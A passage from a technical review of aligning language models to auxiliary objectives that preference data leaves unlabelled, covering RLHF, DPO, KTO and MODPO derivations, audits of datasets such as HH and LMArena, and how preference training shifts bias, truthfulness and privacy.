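# Aligning Language Models to Several Objectives When the Training Data Does Not Label Them

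## How models are trained on preferences, and what it means for an objective to be missing

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and so, token by token, to every possible response to a prompt. Training on internet text teaches it to produce likely continuations, which are often poor answers. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements of its answers, which is called alignment or preference training. These judgements usually record only which of two answers a person preferred overall, but developers tend to care about other qualities too. For example, a company building a homework helper wants answers that please the user and that a ten-year-old can read, but its dataset may not record reading age. Here, overall preference is the preference objective, and reading age is an auxiliary objective, meaning one that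 the developer sets and the dataset does not label.

### From human comparisons to a reward

Most later work follows the three steps that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team split each ranking into pairs. A preference pair contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose"). The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

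To get from pairs to a number that training can raise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has about a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

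A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, is small when the chosen response gets the higher number. The labels are noisy. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

With a reward in hand, the developer trains the model $\pi$ to maximise

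$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses written by the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and it is reliable only on responses similar to those it saw in training. Without the penalty, the trained model will eventually produce text that scores high but reads badly.

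### Reinforcement learning: PPO

A response is a string of discrete tokens, so the reward cannot be backpropagated through the sampled text to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses and uses their scores to update the model. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts these scores. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted score, so a response that scores 0.8 when the value function predicted 0.5 has an advantage of 0.3. The update then makes the tokens of responses with positive advantage more likely and those of responses with negative advantage less likely.

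"Proximal" means that the size of each step is limited. PPO divides a token's new probability by its probability at the start of the round and clips the ratio, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a good response has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective in that round. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. These tasks used small networks to control simulated bodies, so the results show why the limit exists but little about how PPO behaves on language. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative, but still presents PPO with the same clipped ratio and learned value function.

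### Preference losses: DPO and KTO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor sampling. The KL-penalised objective has a known optimum, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from reading that optimum backwards:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

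$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

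The first line is the optimum, and the second solves it for the reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference in the third line. The fourth line puts that difference into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the parameters by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. The result is an ordinary classification loss on pairs. Its gradient always pushes up the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

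It is less clear how closely this matches the original objective in practice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) agree that the two problems share an optimum, but they found that the loss constrains the model differently before it reaches that optimum. The KL divergence is an average over the responses the model currently generates, whereas the DPO loss can constrain the model only on the responses in the dataset. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell during training, both with DPO and with related methods.

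*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs. The loss compares a response's log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model with a baseline, an estimate of how far the trained model has drifted overall. It rewards the model for putting desirable responses above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. The reward follows an S-shaped curve, so a response already far from the baseline on either side has almost no further effect. Two weights set how much the desirable and undesirable examples count, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the undesirable ones for a task such as preventing toxicity. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to improve a single quality, the factuality of reasoning models.

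DPO and KTO are offline methods: they train on a fixed dataset. PPO is usually on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses the model has just written. But reinforcement learning losses can also be used offline. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO's clipped loss on a fixed dataset, with a dummy reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Offline training is faster because sampling text from a large model is slow, but it can reinforce only responses that are already in the dataset. If none of them is both helpful and easy to read, an on-policy method may still generate one that is.

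### Several scores, one number

Training needs a single quantity to maximise. The common way to combine several objectives is scalarisation, which usually means multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results (a weighted sum). The table shows four invented versions of a model, each with a helpfulness and a safety score between 0 and 1.

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
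|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Version D is the wrong choice because B beats it on both scores. Moving between any two of A, B and C improves one objective but worsens the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Weighting the objectives selects a point on the front, but no choice of weights selects B, because either A or C always has a weighted score of at least 0.55. A developer who wants B, the balanced model, has to select it another way, such as by maximising helpfulness among the versions with a safety score of at least 0.5.

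*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, demonstrates the same difficulty on a toy problem where the true Pareto front is known. DPO policies trained on labels from one objective, on the pairs where both objectives agreed, or on labels from a weighted sum all missed large parts of the front. Maximising one reward while keeping the other above a minimum came close to it. The problem is tiny (prompts and responses are single numbers between 0 and 1), and the dissertation goes on to propose a constrained method of this kind, so the result shows that the gap can arise but doesn't establish how wide it is for real language models.

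Weights are also easy to misread, because an objective's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its score varies. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gave safety a weight of 0.95 and reading level 0.05, "given their relative importance", but its safety score is near 1 for most ordinary text. If one response scores 0.99 for safety and 0.8 for readability, and another scores 1.00 and 0.2, the weighted sums are 0.98 and 0.96. The more readable and slightly less safe response wins, even though reading level has only a twentieth of the weight.

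### Unlabelled, rare and contradicted objectives

"The data does not cover safety" can describe three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

An objective may be missing only because it is unlabelled. For example, responses in a preference dataset differ in reading level, but nobody recorded the level of each one. A scorer, which is any function that gives a response a number for the auxiliary objective, is enough to fix this because a developer can run it over the whole dataset.

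An objective may be rare, meaning that the dataset has too few examples to learn from. Badrinath and colleagues trained on a mixture of three public preference datasets (Anthropic's HH, OpenAssistant and SHP) in which a classifier marked fewer than 5 per cent of the responses as unsafe. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem in evaluation. Their labellers recorded whether each answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice, among other things, but most of these categories were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between models. Even a perfect classifier would not help much, because it would give nearly every response nearly the same score. The dataset needs new prompts that tend to elicit unsafe answers, or responses sampled from the model during training.

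Preference labels can also contradict the objective. In Badrinath and colleagues' data, the chosen response was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2 per cent of pairs and less readable in 54.1 per cent. The safety figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it includes any gap above 0.001 in the classifier's output, and many of those pairs probably differ too little for a reader to notice. The readability figure is close to 50 per cent, which suggests that the labels are nearly unrelated to reading level, with a slight lean towards harder text.

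Some contradictions come from the labelling instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". When a user asks for something harmful, labels made under the training rule can favour the answer that complies. More data of the same kind would then make the model worse on safety. A scorer can reveal this conflict but not resolve it, so someone has to decide how much user preference to give up, by setting a weight or a floor.

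An objective can be missing in all three ways at once, as safety was in Badrinath and colleagues' data. The data had no human labels for safety and few unsafe examples, and in a fifth of the pairs the preferred response was the less safe one, according to the classifier.

### Substitutes for the missing labels

The simplest scorer is a formula. Badrinath and colleagues converted a text's school grade level into a reward that is 1 at fourth grade or below and falls linearly to 0 at ninth grade. A widely used formula for grade level, Flesch-Kincaid, is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't measure meaning. Any sentence of six one-syllable words gets a grade of −1.45, so even six random one-syllable words would receive a reward of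 1.

An off-the-shelf classifier can score qualities that no formula captures. For safety, Badrinath and colleagues used toxic-bert, a public model that estimates the probability that a text falls into each of six categories, such as toxic, obscene or threatening. Their safety score was 1 minus the highest of the six probabilities. Classifiers of this kind can pick up misleading patterns from their training data. If texts that mention a minority group were often abusive, the classifier may treat any mention of the group as a sign of abuse. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier findings that, for this reason, efforts to reduce toxicity made models worse at text from under-represented groups. A classifier also misses harms outside its categories. For example, calm instructions for injecting heroin contain no insult, threat or obscenity.

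A developer can also borrow a reward model trained on other data, such as a harmlessness model from another team's labelled conversations. Such a model scores the whole response and can pick up distinctions that are hard to write down, but it typically misjudges text unlike its training data. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who produced their training data 72.4 per cent of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. This drop in accuracy is small, but only the labellers were different. A borrowed reward model is usually applied to new prompts and a new model's style as well, so the drop is likely to be larger.

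The remaining option is a judge model, a language model that compares two responses according to written criteria. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which people supplied only a text rubric for harmlessness and a language model did the labelling. A judge model is the most flexible substitute, since a new objective requires only a paragraph of instructions. Judge models have biases of their own, such as a tendency to choose longer answers.

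### Where a score can enter training

Suppose the homework company now has a scorer for reading level, $s(x,y)$. In reinforcement learning, the company adds $w \cdot s(x,y)$ to the reward and changes nothing else. PPO computes the advantage from the reward's value and never differentiates the scorer, so the scorer can be a formula, a classifier, a judge model's output converted to a number, or a lookup table.

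The DPO loss, by contrast, depends only on the probabilities of two responses under two models, the constant $\beta$, and which response people chose. It stays the same even if the company adds a reading level to every response in the dataset. When the chosen response is the harder one to read, DPO pushes the model towards it, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The company could instead let the scorer pick the winner of each pair. Plain DPO can train on these labels, but it treats a win by 0.51 to 0.49 the same as a win by 0.99 to 0.01, and the human preference is lost wherever the scorer overrules it. KTO can use a little more of the information in the scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest marking responses above some threshold as desirable and giving extreme scores more weight, and they leave losses built directly on scores to future work. Other methods change the loss itself. Multi-objective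 DPO (MODPO) adds the scores as a margin between the two responses, while Badrinath and colleagues' Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) adds a second term that trains the model to imitate high-scoring responses more strongly.

Reinforcement learning can train a model on any score, so it also reinforces the score's mistakes. A model trained only on the Flesch-Kincaid formula would be rewarded as much for six meaningless one-syllable words as for a clear explanation. In a full training run, only the preference reward and the KL penalty discourage such output.

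## Audits of preference datasets and of the models trained on them

Badrinath and colleagues trained on a mixture of conversations with an assistant (HH), crowd-sourced dialogues (OpenAssistant) and Reddit answers (SHP). Unsafe responses are rare in this mixture, and its labels sometimes contradict both safety and readability.

Because unsafe responses are rare, the model is trained on few of them. If 5 per cent of responses are unsafe and the data is well shuffled, a batch of 32 responses contains one or two unsafe ones on average, and about one batch in five contains none.

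The chosen response is the less safe one in 22.2 per cent of pairs, but this figure doesn't show which way the labels lean overall, because some of the other pairs have practically equal safety scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports toxicity scores for about 100,000 pairs from HH. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, gave a score above 0.5 to 5.7 per cent of the chosen responses and 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones, so the HH labels lean towards less toxic text on average. But SFT imitates only the chosen responses, and some of those are still toxic by this measure.

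The chosen response is harder to read than the rejected one in about half of the pairs, but this count ignores the size of each gap. The models that Badrinath and colleagues trained with plain DPO or KTO wrote harder text than the SFT model. Neither loss includes reading level, so this drift has to come from something correlated with it, such as longer sentences or more technical vocabulary.

Some labels are bad. Badrinath and colleagues give an example from OpenAssistant in which a user asks for the worst profane words, and the chosen response, a rant about human stupidity, is neither helpful nor polite.

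### How much of the data concerns social values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked more broadly at which values datasets cover. They drew up seven categories of values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers sorted 6,501 HH examples into them by hand. On a trial set of 200, the annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then trained a classifier on the hand-labeled examples and ran it over all of HH and two other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Alpaca, a set of instructions answered by GPT-4.

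| Category, share of examples | HH, chosen | HH, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The two HH columns can't show that the people who labelled HH were indifferent to justice. Both columns repeat the whole conversation and normally differ only in the last answer, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens. The categories also largely follow what the user asked about. For example, the annotators put a question about buying a slave under justice and rights, although the assistant only replied "Are you sure you want to do that?" Two responses to the same prompt will therefore usually fall into the same category, whichever one people preferred.

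The audit measures how often a subject comes up. It found justice and rights in about 3,000 pairs in HH and about eight examples in WebGPT. These counts are rough, because the classifier was right only about 80 per cent of the time. It assigned 1.76 per cent of HH to justice and rights, little more than half of the 3.12 per cent that the annotators found by hand in their sample. It was weakest on empathy and well-being, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63 and 0.65.

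The hand annotation also found chosen responses that no developer would want a model to copy. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen response suggested changing the definition of a woman and using the word "Wombo" instead. Obi and colleagues report several such cases but not how often they occur.

### Which features people actually preferred

To find out what the labels reward, an audit has to compare the two responses in each pair. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets, including HH and the Reddit data in SHP, without deciding in advance which features to look for. They turned each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text) and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such a list as a few active features, then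 learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for any given pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words after seeing five pairs where it was strong, and the team dropped descriptions that failed to predict the feature on other pairs. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $y = 1$ means that people preferred the first response, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the first response relative to the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. We include $\ell$ because people often prefer longer answers. Without it, people would appear to prefer a feature that merely tends to appear in longer answers.

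In HH, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win, which fits the dataset's lean towards less toxic text. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, a refusal lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the strongest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues examined these pairs and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers often contained unsafe content.

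Preferences about tone also differ between HH and the Reddit data. Reddit users favoured slang and flippant jokes, which the people who labelled HH marked down. Badrinath and colleagues combined both sources in one training set, as many developers do, and an ordinary preference loss does not account for which community a label came from. A model trained on the mixture may learn a compromise that neither group would have chosen.

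Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair are equally easy to read, the labels can't show whether people care about reading level. They compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The pairs in PRISM, which sampled responses from 21 models, differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. The pairs in Community Alignment, which prompted one model for four answers with different values, differed in substance. A developer can check how the responses differ before paying for any labels.

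A preference can also result from the choice of prompts. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

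The features only partly predict people's choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they scored 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method, in which a language model proposes written principles that would reproduce the labels. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, this method found fewer significant preferences and missed the LMArena votes against refusals.

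### What happens to a model that trains on general preferences

A bias in the labels does not necessarily appear in the trained model. Li and colleagues tested this with four models, Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-7B. They fine-tuned the models on the chosen responses in HH, then trained them further with either PPO or DPO. They tested the models before fine-tuning, after it, and again after PPO or DPO. The training did not target the five qualities they measured, except through HH's general aim of harmlessness.

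| Quality | Test | Change after PPO or DPO, compared with the untrained model | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotype bias | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Say whether 983 immoral actions are wrong | Share missed down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
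| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Withhold 1,800 pieces of personal information just given in confidence | Leakage up 12% | PPO or DPO |

The percentages are relative to the starting value and are averaged over the four models and both algorithms. For bias, the rate of agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

The toxicity result matches the composition of the data. In SFT, the model learns to imitate some toxic responses. The preference step then lowers toxicity because the rejected responses are even more toxic, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with non-toxic openings and with instructions to be rude.

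I would not treat the bias and ethics results as two separate findings. In both tests, the model answers yes or no. In the bias test, "yes" means agreeing with a stereotype. In the ethics test, "yes" means recognising that an action is wrong, and every action on the list is wrong. A model that had merely become more inclined to say yes would therefore score worse on the bias test and better on the ethics test. Including harmless actions in the ethics test would have exposed this.

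Li and colleagues similarly suggest that bias increased because preference data teaches the model to agree with the user. But most of the increase came from SFT, which does not use the rejected responses. Imitating any chatty, cooperative assistant might have had the same effect, and the study did not include a training run on the rejected responses to check this. The privacy result is easier to connect to the preference labels, since leakage rose mainly in the PPO and DPO steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to pairs about helpfulness, which favour doing what the user most recently asked, even when the user said earlier that the information was private.

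So general preference training can improve an unlabelled objective, worsen it or leave it unchanged, and the preference step does not always cause the change. A developer who compares only the SFT model with the final model would miss most of the changes in bias and truthfulness.

### Tracing a change back to the data

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the training examples responsible. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for more:

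$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ show how changing the parameters would change the loss on the training example $z$ and the test example $z'$. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. If an update that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$, the influence is negative. Inverting $H$ for billions of parameters is infeasible, so they compressed the difference between the trained and untrained weights and then used an approximation called DataInf. They rescaled the results to between −1 and 1, with positive scores for examples that pushed towards the change they had observed.

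Most examples that looked harmful to the team got the scores the team expected. Sometimes a few examples accounted for most of the influence, as with truthfulness in the SFT step of Pythia-6.9B. Li and colleagues propose deleting such examples, but they did not retrain a model without them, so the scores remain predictions. For PPO, the scores measure influence on the reward model, not on the language model trained with it. Li and colleagues also call the method theoretically sound because the losses are convex, but the argument requires the losses to be convex in the parameters, and in a deep network they are not.

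Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer, then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing gets 25 per cent, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Accuracy on the other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

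This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the labels had taught the reward model to penalize refusals. However, nobody in this experiment trained a language model with the corrected reward, so the effect on a chatbot is untested. Swapping the labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's. The refusal feature here serves as a scorer for an auxiliary objective and is used to edit the preference data before training.

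### Larger models and unpublished data

Pythia and Llama-7B date from 2023 and are very small by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues expect the same trends in larger models because earlier work found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. But that finding concerns how trustworthy large models are, and it is little evidence of how preference training changes them.

The choice of algorithm may matter more than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Their models had similar ethics scores after PPO and DPO, but Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, built a synthetic preference dataset in which they could control the values, and found that different preference algorithms led to different values even on identical data. An audit of the dataset alone can't predict that difference.

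Outsiders can't audit the preference data behind commercial models, so they can't work out how often the chosen responses are the less safe ones. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers name helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as objectives, but they rarely explain which takes priority when these conflict, and they disclose little about how they select prompts or filter the data.

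## Theory: adding an unlabelled objective to a preference loss

If the labels ignore or contradict an objective, a developer can score every response in the dataset on that objective, but the DPO loss has no term for those scores. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds one by repeating the derivation of DPO with a weighted sum of rewards in place of a single reward. The resulting method is called multi-objective DPO (MODPO).

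### Deriving MODPO

Let $r_p$ be the hidden reward behind the human labels and $s$ the scorer's output, such as the homework company's reading-level score. The weights $w_p$ and $w_s$ add up to 1. The company wants the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[w_p\, r_p(x,y) + w_s\, s(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Only the reward has changed, so the optimum has the same form as in DPO. In logarithms, it is

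$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{w_p\, r_p(x,y) + w_s\, s(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the preference reward gives

$$r_p(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_p}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\beta}{w_p}\log Z(x) - \frac{w_s}{w_p}\,s(x,y)$$

The company can't observe $r_p$, but it has labels that depend on it, and it can compute $s$ for any response. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels from the difference in $r_p$ between the two responses, and that difference goes into the Bradley-Terry model. With $h(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the loss is

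$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_p}\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big] - \frac{w_s}{w_p}\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right]$$

The second part is the margin, a fixed number for each pair that the company can compute before training. Suppose the chosen response is hard to read and scores 0, the rejected one is easy and scores 1, and the weights are 0.2 for preference and 0.8 for reading level. The margin then adds 4 to the argument of $\sigma$. Since $\sigma(4)$ is 0.98, the untrained model already fits the label almost perfectly, and training on this pair changes it very little. If the scores were reversed, the argument would start at −4, and the model would have to raise the chosen response's probability a lot relative to the rejected one's to fit the label.

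This takes two more lines of code than DPO. Several scorers can be added in the same way, as a weighted sum of their score differences. The preference weight can't be zero, because the formula divides by it.

The units of the score also matter. The labels fix the scale of $r_p$, but a toxicity classifier or a readability formula has its own scale. Multiplying the score by ten has the same effect on the margin as making $w_s/w_p$ ten times larger.

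### The same optimum as reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues claim that MODPO has the same optimal models as multi-objective RLHF, in which a developer trains a reward model for each objective and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted sum of their outputs. Their proof starts from DPO's formula, which expresses any reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it. Applying the formula to a sum $r + g$, where $g$ is any function of the prompt and the response, and then subtracting $g$ shows that every reward $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - g$ for some model $\pi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A loss with a margin can therefore still represent every preference reward, and the model that fits the true preference reward is also optimal for the weighted objective.

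The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels for one objective, that a weighted sum is the right way to combine the objectives, and that the developer knows the other rewards exactly. In practice the developer has only a scorer, and its errors shift the optimum under both methods.

A shared optimum also doesn't guarantee that training on a real dataset will reach it. Fitting the true preference reward requires enough labels to estimate how often people prefer one response to the other, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

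### When the label and the score disagree

Badrinath and colleagues argue that MODPO fails when the scores contradict the labels, which is when a developer most needs it. Their argument rests on the gradient. If $u$ is the argument of $\sigma$ in the loss, then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\frac{\beta}{w_p}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

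Training moves the model against the gradient, so each pair pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-u)$. This weight always lies between 0 and 1. A high score for the rejected response can shrink the push but can't reverse it. (The factor $\beta/w_p$ is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect how much one pair counts against another.)

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and only the margin remains. In the reading-level example, $u$ is 4 and the weight is $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$. Plain DPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.5. The company asked for easier text, but this pair still pushes the model towards harder text, about 28 times more weakly than in DPO. As reading level gets more weight relative to preference, the push shrinks towards zero, and Badrinath and colleagues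 conclude that gradient descent can no longer train the model.

The paper's appendix derives the margin again but swaps the two responses in the last few equations, which could cause errors in an implementation of the loss. The gradient in the main text has them in the right order.

### Pairs with both labels

The calculation above used a single label. If many people compared these two responses, some would pick the easier one. Suppose that 20 per cent do. When the label flips, the margin changes sign too, and the push towards the easier response has a weight of $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. The average push towards the harder response is then

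$$0.8 \times 0.018 - 0.2 \times 0.982 = -0.18$$

The minority labels outweigh the majority, and the model moves towards easier text, as the company intended.

More generally, if a share $p$ of people prefer a response that the margin $m$ counts against, the average push towards it at the start of training is $p - \sigma(m)$. With a margin of 4, the push reverses once more than 1.8 per cent of the labels favour the other response. Training then continues until the predicted probability of the majority choice matches the observed 80 per cent, at $u = \log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the harder response is then about 190 times less likely, relative to the easier one, than it was under the reference model, which matches the formula for $\pi^*$.

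So the optimum is sound in expectation, and the failure that Badrinath and colleagues describe arises when each pair has one fixed label. The loss then keeps falling as $u$ grows, so a model that could fit every pair separately would keep moving towards the chosen response, ever more slowly. Plain DPO has the same weakness, because with one fixed label no finite log-ratio minimises its loss, whatever $\beta$ is.

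Real datasets mostly have one label per pair, but a language model doesn't learn each pair separately. A training step that makes one answer harder to read tends to make others harder to read too, so different pairs act partly as repeats of each other. MODPO gives more weight to pairs whose label and score agree.

Badrinath and colleagues' data shows how this could work. The chosen response was the harder one in 54.1 per cent of their pairs. For simplicity, we assume that it was the easier one in all the other pairs, that every pair has a margin of size 1, and that pushes from different pairs add up. The pairs that favour easier text then have a weight of 0.731 and the rest 0.269, so the net push towards easier text is $0.459 \times 0.731 - 0.541 \times 0.269 = 0.19$. Under plain DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the net push is −0.04, which is towards harder text.

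The margin does have to be large enough to reverse the net push, which under the same assumptions happens at about 0.16. Badrinath and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, so reading level contributed at most 0.05 to any margin, unless they scaled up the combined score relative to the preference reward. The safety score hardly differs within most pairs. In their comparison, MODPO and plain DPO produced text of almost the same reading level. Margins that were too small would explain this better than margins so large that the push vanished.

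Zhou and colleagues also show that MODPO can optimise scores without human preferences. The developer labels pairs of the SFT model's responses at random. Random labels favour neither response, so the scores alone steer the model. Using three scorers for long answers to questions, they reported better trade-offs than with reinforcement learning, although they measured success with the same reward models they had used in training. About half of the random labels must have contradicted the combined score, so such contradictions alone don't stop MODPO from learning.

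### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Badrinath and colleagues also argue that pairwise labels are an inefficient way to specify what a developer wants. Suppose the developer wants an exact ranking of every possible response to a prompt. The $|A|$ responses can be ordered in $|A|!$ ways. In the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so finding the right one takes at least $\log_2(|A|!)$ comparisons, which grows in proportion to $|A| \log |A|$. For $|S|$ prompts, the total grows as $|S||A| \log |A|$.

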